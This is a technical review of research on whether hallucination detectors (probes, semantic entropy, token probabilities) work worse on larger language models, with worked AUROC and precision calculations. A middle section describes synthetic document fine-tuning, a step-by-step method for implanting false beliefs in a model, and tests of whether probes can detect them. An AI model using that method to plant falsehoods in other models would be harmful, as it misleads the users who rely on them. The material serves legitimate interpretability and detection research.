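where |V| is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it accepts and the total probability of those answers in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, keeps δ small. For a set of questions, the formula uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E|.

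The proof treats errors that the judge wrongly accepts separately from valid answers that it wrongly rejects. Each wrongly accepted error has a probability of at most 1/(2|E|) of appearing in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error. For rejected answers, if δ is zero, the model assigns them the same total probability as the training distribution does. At most |V| of them are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of probability and the rest of the total must fall on errors.

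A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If δ is zero, a model that misjudges 15% of the test items must generate errors at least 29.5% of the time, and a model that generates errors only 5% of the time can misjudge at most 2.8% of the items.

This does not make the model a good detector of its own hallucinations, because the test uses random errors. Suppose a model gives one date a probability of 95% and another date 5% for every birthday question. The likelier date is right for 95% of the questions, and the other date is right for the rest. This model is perfectly calibrated, and 9.5% of the answers it generates are wrong. Both probabilities are far above the threshold of 1/364, so the judge accepts every answer the model generates, including all of its errors. Yet it misjudges only 0.14%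 of the Is-It-Valid items, because it accepts just one of the 364 wrong dates for each question. A threshold between 5% and 95% would catch half of the model's errors, but the other half have the same 95% probability as almost all of its correct answers.

Kalai and colleagues use the inequality to explain why models trained on flawless data still make errors. They do not claim that it predicts how well detectors work.

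### The case for harder detection

The opposing case also has three premises:

1. Some of a model's errors are easier to detect than others.
2. As models improve, the easily detected errors disappear faster.
3. Detectors do not improve enough on the remaining errors to compensate.

The tests of recognition support the claim that errors differ, since resampling catches wrong answers that change between samples (inconsistent errors) but misses those that stay the same (self-consistent errors). Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

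However, it does not follow that any error left in a very capable model must be one it treats as true. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out if they are missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors about such facts, using the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. This share, sr, estimates how often a new question will concern a fact the model has never seen. With a probability of at least 99%,

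generation error ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound needs a lot of data, because the term with N equals 0.90 for 10,000 examples and 0.12 for a million.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier form of the result, with the opposite dependence on corpus size. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are.

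The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues also describes a calibrated model that nearly reaches the lower limit. It memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it answers "I don't know" as often as the training data would, and otherwise picks uniformly among all possible answers. Each guess at an unseen birthday would have a probability of at most 1/365, so repeated guesses would be spread across the year and semantic entropy would easily detect the errors. In a similar real example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday.

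Missing knowledge therefore makes errors hard to detect only if something also makes the model give the same wrong answer each time. Falsehoods in the training data can do this, because the model may learn them the same way it learns facts. Later training could also contribute. Kalai and colleagues note that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. This explains why developers might end up with models that guess, but it does not show that a model would make the same guess in every sample.

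The lower limit on errors also applies only to calibrated models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give this example and say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

### How the mix of errors changes AUROC

If easily detected errors do disappear faster, the overall score can fall even though a detector works as well as before on each kind of error. This follows from the definition of AUROC as the probability that a random false statement scores above a random true one. Let wₖ be the share of errors that belong to class k. A random error comes from that class with probability wₖ, so

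AUROC = Σ wₖ · AUROCₖ

where AUROCₖ compares the errors in class k with the full set of true statements. The formula requires the detector and the true statements to stay the same.

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.91 on errors that vary between samples and 0.73 on self-consistent errors. These illustrative values are close to what Tan and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, but they trained a separate probe for each type of error, so no single detector produced both figures. The table shows how the detector would perform on 1,000 answers from each of two models, using invented error counts.

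| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that vary between samples | 240 | 40 |
| Self-consistent errors | 60 | 60 |
| Mix of errors | 80:20 | 40:60 |
| Overall AUROC | 0.874 | 0.802 |

The overall score is 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.874 for the weaker model and 0.4 × 0.91 + 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.802 for the stronger one. It falls even though neither class has become harder to detect. To keep it at 0.874, the detector's AUROC on self-consistent errors would have to rise from 0.73 to 0.85. The argument that detection will get harder depends on the detector improving by less than this.

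AUROC can also fall while fewer errors escape detection. If the detector caught 75% of the varying errors and 40% of the self-consistent ones at some threshold, it would miss 96 errors from the weaker model and 46 from the stronger one. Recall would still fall, from 68% to 54%.

In practice, the true statements usually change. In this example the stronger model gets 200 more answers right, perhaps only barely. If the detector scores these borderline correct answers almost as high as errors, the AUROC falls further. With an AUROC of 0.65 against the 200 new correct answers and 0.802 against the 700 old ones, the total would be 0.77. Most studies also train a new probe for each model, so the detector changes. An overall AUROC for each model cannot separate these causes, but a separate AUROC for each class of error, measured on questions that both models got right or both got wrong, would remove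 much of the ambiguity.

### How fewer errors lower precision

A lower base rate has a different effect. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate. The detector correctly flags a share r·b of all statements and wrongly flags a share f·(1 − b), so

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The next table applies this to 1,000 statements, with recall fixed at 70% and the false-positive rate at 10%.

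| Base rate | Errors flagged | Errors missed | True statements flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 280 | 120 | 60 | 82% |
| 5% | 35 | 15 | 95 | 27% |

The detector separates true statements from false ones equally well in both rows, but its precision falls at the lower base rate because there are fewer errors to find and more true statements to flag by mistake. To bring precision back to 82% without losing recall, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.8%.

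The same thing happens at every threshold, so the whole precision-recall curve drops and AUC-PR falls. To estimate the drop roughly, suppose that recall equals the false-positive rate raised to the power 0.155, which gives 70% recall at a 10% false-positive rate. AUROC is then 0.87 at any base rate, but AUC-PR is about 0.86 when 40% of statements are false and 0.60 when 5% are.

Hron and colleagues found that AUC-PR fell as their models grew, but a lower base rate of errors would by itself also lower AUC-PR. Researchers can avoid this distortion by comparing AUROC instead, or by discarding statements at random until each model's test set has the same share of errors. The drop in precision would still affect users. With the stronger model, nearly three out of four warnings would be false alarms, although the detector would miss only 15 errors instead of 120.

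### Whether a reliable detector can exist

These calculations assume a detector that already works to some degree. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector can be fully reliable and whether detection should become easier as models improve.

Hallucination detection can be modelled as a game on a countable set of statements. There is a known list of possible worlds, each making a particular set of statements true. An adversary picks the real world K and a set G of statements that the language model can produce. At each step the detector receives another true statement, and every true statement appears eventually. The detector may check whether particular statements belong to G, and then guesses whether G contains anything false. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

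Karbasi and colleagues prove that an algorithm given only true statements can learn to detect hallucinations exactly when those statements are enough to identify the real world from a list of possible worlds. Computer scientists have studied this second problem, called language identification, since the 1960s, and it is unsolvable for most lists.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the language model can produce all of them. In one world they are all true, and for each number n there is another world in which only the first n are true. The adversary shows statement 1 repeatedly until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates. The detector must eventually guess this, because the model would be hallucinating if only statement 1 were true. The adversary then shows statement 2 until the detector makes the same guess, and continues in this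 way. Every statement eventually appears, so they are all true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector has guessed infinitely many times that it does.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an incorrect example. They use a list in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, and they state that no detector exists for it. Identification is easy, however, because the smallest number seen so far will eventually be the one that generates the set. The error does not affect the theorem.

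If the detector is also given false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every list of worlds. In the proof, the detector checks whether any statement labelled false belongs to G. Every statement eventually appears with a label, so the detector will eventually find any falsehood in G. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training detectors on expert-labelled errors. But the detector in the proof only looks up labelled statements, whereas a probe must generalise to unlabelled ones.

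The game also differs greatly from the practical task, because the detector decides whether the model can produce any falsehood, not whether a given sentence is false. Most language models give every string some probability, so, as Kalai and Vempala observe, they must hallucinate with some probability, and the detector's question is already answered. The detector has unlimited time but no access to probabilities or hidden states. G can be any set, and neither theorem includes a measure of the model's capability, so the theorems do not show whether detection becomes easier as models improve.

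## Experiments that control what the model has learned

When a language model gets a fact wrong, researchers usually cannot tell why. The fact may have been missing from the training data, the model may have seen it without memorising it, or the data may have contained a falsehood that the model memorised. These causes could leave different traces for a detector to find. Researchers can separate the causes by controlling the data, either building the training set from scratch or training a known falsehood into an existing model.

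### Models trained only on a database

Hron and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet of subject, predicate and object. One triplet might link an album to the title of one of its tracks. They turned each triplet into a short string and trained models only on these strings. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a predicate and checked whether the object it supplied was in the database.

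The researchers divided the facts into three sets. Both the language models and the detectors could train on the "fully visible" set, only the language models trained on the "partially visible" set, and neither trained on the "invisible" set. All the facts about a subject went into the same set, because one fact can imply another, as a date of birth implies an age. The fully visible set held 556 million triplets, but most of the results come from versions with 1% or 10% of the data, which were small enough to train on for many passes.

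Larger and longer-trained models made fewer errors on the facts they had seen. Adding more facts raised the error rate of a model of a given size, because each triplet appeared only once per pass and few could be worked out from the others. With ordinary random sampling (temperature 1), the largest model, with 1.61 billion parameters, still got about 5% of seen facts wrong after the longest training on the 1% version. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token, the rate fell to about 1.5%, but the model gave fewer of the valid objects when there were several, such as when a paper has several authors. On unseen facts, every model was wrong at least half the time, and very long training eventually made this worse.

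### Detectors for the database models

The researchers trained separate detectors for each language model and compared two designs. A "head" detector adds a new output layer to the language model and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is much like a linear probe. A "full" detector starts as a copy of the language model, and training then adjusts all its weights. The researchers meant the full detectors to roughly estimate the best a model could do by criticising its own answers or learning to say "I don't know".

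They also set the detector two tasks. In the sentence task, it reads the whole triplet and predicts whether the object is wrong. In the token task, it reads the hidden state at each token of the answer to flag the first token that rules out every correct object.

The researchers had each language model answer every question in its own training set five times at temperature 1. They used 90% of these answers to train the detectors, 5% to tune them and 5% to test them. The published detector results therefore cover only facts that the model had seen, and leave out errors about unseen facts, which were far more common.

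Full detectors did better than head detectors. Detector accuracy tended to rise with the size of the language model, which Hron and colleagues attributed at least partly to larger models making fewer errors. AUC-PR tended to fall with size and was lowest for the largest models, so they concluded that stronger models' errors are harder to detect.

### Does the conclusion hold?

Hron and colleagues plot AUC-PR against each model's hallucination rate. Because AUC-PR depends on the base rate, detectors that guessed at random would also produce a rising line. They concede in their limitations section that the imbalance between correct and wrong answers "had a strong effect" on detector performance. They did not try to correct for it beyond reporting AUC-PR and the precision-recall curves.

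The comparison of the two tasks has the same problem. Accuracy was higher on the token task, and AUC-PR was higher on the sentence task. But a correct answer of several tokens adds several correct examples to the token task, while a wrong answer adds only one wrong token. Errors are therefore rarer in the token task, which by itself would raise accuracy and lower AUC-PR.

Comparing full and head detectors avoids this problem because, for a given language model and task, both are tested on answers with the same share of errors.

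It is possible to remove the effect of the base rate from a precision-recall curve. If p is the precision at some threshold, r the recall and b the base rate, the false-positive rate is

f = r·b·(1 − p) / (p·(1 − b))

The table applies this to two invented models.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 5% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 80% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 8.3% | 6.1% |

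The larger model's detector has far lower precision, but it finds the same share of errors while flagging a smaller share of correct answers. The larger model's errors would be harder to separate at this recall only if precision fell below 24%. Applying the formula at each point on a published curve, with the matching error rate, would give the corresponding ROC curve and its AUROC.

Calculating AUROC directly from the detectors' scores, or balancing the test sets, would be simpler, but the detectors for larger models would still have had a smaller share of errors to learn from. A decisive comparison would train each detector on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and then report AUROC. Nobody appears to have published either the simpler re-analysis or the new experiment.

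The detectors may also have been looking mostly for errors caused by random sampling. The largest model was wrong about 5% of the time at temperature 1 and 1.5% at temperature 0. Questions it got wrong at temperature 0 can account for at most 1.5 of those 5 percentage points, so at least 70% of its errors at temperature 1 came from questions it answered correctly without random sampling. The main detector results on this dataset come from models trained for 100 passes instead of 200, so the share may differ somewhat for them.

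These errors count as recognised under a test that repeats the question at temperature 0, so the study is poor evidence that a stronger model's remaining errors are the ones it treats as true. The study also could not include falsehoods learned from the data, because the database contained none.

The experiment still shows that larger models made fewer errors on seen facts and that precision dropped, but it does not establish that the errors became harder to tell from correct answers.

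### Guesses that follow a pattern

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did report AUROC in a later controlled experiment, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including a birth city, a university and an employer. They trained small models on descriptions of half of them and kept others for testing. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. This imitates real patterns, such as the link between surnames ending in "-kov" and Russian birthplaces.

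When ρ was 0, some detectors worked well. As ρ rose, AUROC fell for detectors based on token probabilities, attention (how the model weighs earlier tokens) and hidden states. The same happened when the researchers trained an existing open model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the invented people. A change in the base rate alone cannot explain this fall. A more likely explanation is that the model has little reason to prefer any city for someone it doesn't know, so its uncertainty is detectable until a strong pattern links the surname to one city and the model gives that city confidently.

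Wang, Dong and colleagues support this with a theorem about a simplified learning problem. Under their assumptions, a model that fits every training example and generalises well will also be confident about unseen cases that fit the pattern. But in their set-up the pattern holds 99% of the time, so nearly all of these confident predictions are correct. The theorem shows that confidence cannot separate unseen cases from memorised ones, but it does not address whether confidence can separate false answers from true ones.

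They also describe such hallucinations as "immune to model scaling". They compared models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, measuring how often the models recalled facts about known people and how often they declined to answer questions about unknown people. Stronger patterns reduced both rates at every size. They did not measure detectors' AUROC in this comparison, so it does not show whether these errors get harder to detect as models grow.

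### Training a falsehood into a model

To study falsehoods that a model has learned from text, researchers can put them there. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a method called synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true.
2. Have a language model write about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.
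3. Train an existing model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The main experiments implanted one fact at a time in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news to obvious nonsense. For comparison, the researchers tried a persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and a technique that edits particular associations in the model's weights.

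Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the false facts in related tasks. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, these tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. But when the researchers told the models to ignore what they had been taught and reason from first principles, prompted models often went back to the true fact, while fine-tuned models mostly kept the false belief.

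Models learned obvious falsehoods less firmly. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (the correct law uses the square) and used this rule to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the rule as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that a model gave to a false claim before this training was a good predictor of how firmly the model learned it, explaining around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

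### How truth probes score implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether they could detect the falsehoods from the model's hidden states. They trained a linear probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to pairs of statements, one matching the implanted fact and one matching the truth. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

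This probe had learned what true statements usually look like, so the researchers also ran a harder test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested whether it could classify the one left out. They call this an adversarial probe because it searches for any linear direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The implanted true facts keep the probe from succeeding merely by detecting signs of fine-tuning.

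| Type of false fact | Example | Standard probe, 70B model | Adversarial probe, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly scored as true | Missed all of them |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly scored as true | Missed three of five |
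| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly scored as true | Detected |
| Obvious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often scored as true | Detected |

These results fit the idea that a false statement leaves a trace when it conflicts with something the model has learned. The probe detected the claims that contradicted basic science, but it missed every false claim about events after the training data ended, where the model had no earlier knowledge for the claims to contradict.

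Another possible explanation is that the probe picked up the style of the synthetic documents. When the researchers examined one of the adversarial probes, they found that it partly responded to how ordinary a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text does. If the probe was responding to style, detecting an implanted fact would not mean that the model disbelieved the fact.

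The standard probe has the opposite weakness, because it also scored false claims as true when they came only from a system prompt, even though prompted models often gave these claims up when challenged. A "true" score from such a probe may mean only that the model is following its instructions. Before calling a falsehood unrecognised, one would also want to check whether the model maintains it when challenged.

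Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different method to read hidden states, the "Jacobian lens". It translates a hidden state from the middle of the model into the words it points towards, and they measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. They applied it to versions of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned on one false fact each. Such words were rare when a model processed its own implanted fact, but they appeared when the prompt supplied a false fact that the model had not trained on. Implanting one falsehood had therefore not stopped the model from registering other falsehoods.

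The original Qwen model also showed these words when a false fact appeared in its prompt. This seems to conflict with the result that prompting alone can fool a truth probe, but the two studies used different models and prompts. Slocum and colleagues chose the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger placed a bare statement between tags. The original Qwen model was also reading text written by another model, because it would not normally have answered as though the fact were true.

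Neither readout measures belief directly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers cannot assume a model believes an implanted fact, since it may be playing a role or hold the belief only in some contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats measurement as the central problem, on the grounds that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs that researchers could check.

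### The effect of model size on implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts into models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Larger models adopted the facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from limited fine-tuning.

This comparison used only the models' answers, not probes. The researchers cite it to justify running the adversarial probes on an 8-billion-parameter model, but it does not show that probes would miss the same falsehoods in a larger model's hidden states. A larger model could repeat a falsehood just as firmly and still represent it differently from a truth.

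The only probe scores for models of different sizes come from *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It describes tests of three falsehoods implanted in Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives a probe's average estimate of the probability that statements of each falsehood are true.

| Implanted falsehood | 3B model, before → after | 8B model, before → after |
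|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| A new dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| Mathematical results that depend on location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.94 |

The larger model resisted the baking claim more than the smaller one did, but its final score for the mathematical claim was higher. Two models and three claims are too few to establish a trend. The probe also scored the dwarf planet claim as probably true before any training on it, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence that the implant had an effect.

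Fine-tuning also affected other statements. In the 8B model, the gap between the average scores of 40 plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. This does not fully support the LessWrong post's conclusion that training on false facts makes true statements harder to separate from false ones, because training on mathematical text narrowed the gap almost as much, to 0.75. A smaller gap between averages can also leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged.

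Sutradhar and Roger suggest that more capable models could become harder to deceive, because they have stronger prior knowledge and may detect contradictions more easily. Their experiments used models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and did not test this, so it is unknown whether implanted falsehoods would be easier or harder to detect with a probe in a much stronger model.

### Implanted facts and natural errors

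A model learns implanted facts in much the same way as some natural errors, by adjusting its weights to predict false text. Slocum and colleagues found that making the people and institutions in the documents look more or less credible had little effect on whether the model came to believe the facts. Even a notice at the top of each document, saying it was written to make a model believe something false, weakened the model's belief in only the most obvious falsehoods. A misconception that many web pages repeat could plausibly take hold in the same way.

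These experiments used far more text on each falsehood than a misconception would usually have in ordinary training, though. The falsehoods usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the main experiments used about 20 million tokens on each fact. This text also came at the end of training, when the model often already knew the correct answer, whereas a misconception learned during ordinary training would compete with the truth from the start.

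Such concentrated training also has side effects. Fine-tuned models tended to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations, although mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced this. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, models fine-tuned on a single false fact also lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. Natural errors need not come with these side effects, so probes trained on implanted facts may learn signs that ordinary mistakes lack.

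Many natural errors are guesses at facts that the model never saw, or saw but failed to memorise, as in the database experiment, rather than claims learned from false text. Implanted facts most closely resemble widely repeated misconceptions, and they show that a linear probe can fail to distinguish such a falsehood from a fact, at least in a model with 8 billion parameters. The experiments with implanted facts do not measure how many of a model's ordinary errors are of this kind.

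## Comparisons of detectors across model sizes

Controlled experiments show where an error came from, but most use small models or a few planted facts. To see how a model's strength affects the detection of ordinary mistakes, researchers run the same detector on public models of several sizes. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies differ in design. Some test models on their own errors, while others supply the errors, and "larger" can refer to the model that generates the text, the model that reads it, or both.

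### The same detectors at 8 and 70 billion parameters

The most detailed comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Obeso and colleagues asked each model for long answers full of names, dates and numbers. They used web search to label these details, counting unverifiable ones as hallucinations, and trained a linear probe and a LoRA probe on each model.

They also scored the details with three output-based signals: perplexity (how low a probability the model assigned to its own tokens), the entropy of the token probabilities, and semantic entropy. To compute semantic entropy for a detail in a long answer, they cut the answer off just before the detail and sampled ten continuations.

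The table gives the AUROC for the 8B model, then for the 70B model. LongFact is a set of fact-seeking prompts, and LongFact++ is the researchers' larger extension, with biographies, citations and court cases. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, or MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Test | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Perplexity |
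|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 → 0.867 | 0.894 → 0.905 | 0.719 → 0.714 | 0.742 → 0.712 | 0.760 → 0.706 |
| LongFact++ | 0.868 → 0.894 | 0.904 → 0.927 | 0.708 → 0.676 | 0.730 → 0.739 | 0.747 → 0.731 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 → 0.873 | 0.896 → 0.906 | 0.654 → 0.604 | 0.665 → 0.647 | 0.651 → 0.645 |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 → 0.948 | 0.965 → 0.983 | 0.910 → 0.810 | 0.938 → 0.842 | 0.902 → 0.812 |
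| MATH | 0.845 → 0.864 | 0.885 → 0.875 | 0.852 → 0.793 | 0.782 → 0.689 | 0.714 → 0.780 |

Probes scored higher on the larger model in nine of ten comparisons, with the LoRA probe on mathematics the only exception. Output-based signals scored lower on the larger model in 13 of 15 comparisons. The exceptions were perplexity on mathematics and token entropy on LongFact++.

For semantic entropy, the decline is clear only on trivia and mathematics. On all three sets of long answers, its recall at a 10% false-positive rate rose with model size, even though its AUROC fell. On LongFact, the share of errors it caught at that rate rose from 27% to 39% with the 70B model.

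The drop on TriviaQA is easier to interpret because of how Obeso and colleagues built that test. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, in equal numbers. When a model is right every time, its answers nearly always share one meaning, so semantic entropy should be close to zero at either size. The fall in AUROC therefore probably comes from the wrong answers. If every correct answer had an entropy of exactly zero, ties would count half and the score would be

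AUROC = 1 − q/2

where q is the share of wrong answers that also have zero entropy. A score of 0.910 would mean that q is 18%, and a score of 0.810 that it is 38%. On questions it always gets wrong, the 70B model may thus give the same wrong answer in every sample about twice as often as the 8B model. These shares are upper limits, because the score also falls if the grouping step splits correct answers that mean the same thing.

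The two models differ in training as well as size, because Llama 3.3 is a later release than Llama 3.1. Each model was tested on its own answers, so the two tests contain different statements. A linear probe on the larger model also takes a longer hidden state as input (8,192 numbers instead of 4,096), and a LoRA probe has more add-on weights. The probes for both models were trained on the same pool of about 25,000 answers, written by all five models in the study. That pool held 2,000 trivia answers from the 8B model and 1,000 from the 70B model, which should have helped detection on the smaller model if it made any difference.

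Detection scores for the other three models do not consistently rise or fall with size. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes for each model on 2,000 of its own long answers. On LongFact, the probes scored 0.895 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.889 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.873 for Gemma-2-9B.

### Changing the writer and the reader separately

Obeso and colleagues used LoRA probes on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each probe on text from all five models to separate the effect of the model that generated the text from the effect of the model reading it. Probes on larger reading models detected hallucinations better in every model's text. Every probe, including the one on the 70B model, did worse on text from larger models.

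The advantage of larger models as detectors has several possible causes. In this experiment, each probe was trained only on its own model's text, with 8,000 long answers from each of the two Llama models and 2,000 from each of the others. The 70B model had the most parameters and the most add-on weights, and it tied with the 8B model for the most training data. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the extra add-on weights may explain part of its lead.

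A smaller check in the same study compared probes on the 8B and 70B models, using the same 224 answers written by the 8B model. The probe on the 8B model scored 0.910 and the probe on the 70B model scored 0.933. When a stronger labelling model, Claude Opus 4, supplied the labels, the scores were 0.923 and 0.941, so the 70B probe led by about 0.02 with either labelling model.

Each probe stays the same while the text changes, so differences between readers cannot explain why it is harder to detect hallucinations in larger models' text. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller reader has not learned and so cannot identify as true. This fits the case where a small model reads a larger model's text, but the 70B model's probe also did worse on the 70B model's own text than on text by smaller models.

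Labelling could contribute, because the researchers counted unverifiable details as hallucinations. If larger models mention more obscure details, a web search will confirm fewer of them. Alternatively, the errors that remain in a stronger model's text may look more like its true statements. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Even so, the two effects together can explain why some studies seem to contradict each other. The AUROC values in the next table are invented, but they follow the pattern Obeso and colleagues found.

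| | Text by the small model | Text by the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small reading model | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Large reading model | 0.92 | 0.90 |

If the small model reads both models' text, AUROC falls from 0.89 on its own text to 0.86 on the large model's, so detection appears to get harder as models grow. If both models read the small model's text, AUROC rises from 0.89 with the small reader to 0.92 with the large one, so detection appears to get easier. If each model reads its own text, AUROC hardly changes, from 0.89 to 0.90. This last comparison would show a decline instead if the large model's text were slightly harder, so that its AUROC on its own text was 0.88.

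Hron and colleagues' database experiment was of this third kind, since each detector started from the model whose answers it judged. Most work on token probabilities and semantic entropy is also of this kind, because these measures usually come from the model that wrote the answer.

### Models tested on their own errors

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models judged their own answers better. Obeso and colleagues got a similar result with newer models. They showed each model a sentence from its own earlier answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia and between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers, and the 70B model did substantially better than the 8B model. Most of the other output-based signals worked worse at the larger size.

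*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older or smaller models. Each model answered the same 500 TriviaQA questions, always choosing the most probable token. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer and at four positions within it. Their main results use the best position and layer for each model. They compared the probes with the model's confidence, measured as the probability of the answer adjusted for its length.

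| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
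| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that probes are close to chance in models below 400 million parameters. Pythia-160M fits this, but GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, scored higher than both 7-billion-parameter models. Above 400 million parameters, probe scores do not rise steadily with size either, and Pythia-1.4B had the best score. Confidence rose with size throughout the Pythia family, but only slightly after 1.4 billion parameters.

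These scores are noisy. Pythia-160M answered only 48 questions correctly, so its AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04, and the standard error is still above 0.02 for the largest models. Choosing the best of five positions and many layers also inflates every probe score.

Roy and colleagues' study is a weak test of how much information the larger models' hidden states contain. Its probe on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.671 on TriviaQA, whereas Obeso and colleagues reached 0.918 with a linear probe on a model of about the same size. Roy and colleagues trained their probe on 500 short answers, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000, many of them long. They also scored the whole answer and removed questions the model answered correctly only some of the time, which probably made their test easier.

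A detector that needs no training avoids the shortage of examples. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, measured how close a model came to choosing a different token. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final hidden state z by a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary, adds a constant, and favours the token with the highest result. If w₁ and b₁ belong to that token, and w₂ and b₂ to an alternative, the hidden state would have to move a distance of at least

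D = |(w₁ − w₂)·z + b₁ − b₂| / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

before the alternative overtook it. The detector divides this distance by a measure of the length of z and averages it over the alternatives and over all tokens in the answer. A low average suggests an error.

Liu and colleagues applied the detector to the Qwen3 family on 1,221 multiple-choice questions that test common sense. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an answer, and the detector scored each model's own text.

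| AUROC | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to alternatives | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.657 |
| Probability of the text | 0.541 | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.603 | 0.593 |
| Perplexity | 0.546 | 0.578 | 0.573 | 0.587 | 0.584 |

All three signals improved between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, but none improved further at 32 billion. The small declines at that size are within the noise expected from a test of this length. The task mattered more than these differences in size. The same detector on the 32B model scored 0.806 on grade-school arithmetic problems and 0.654 on multiple-choice algebra.

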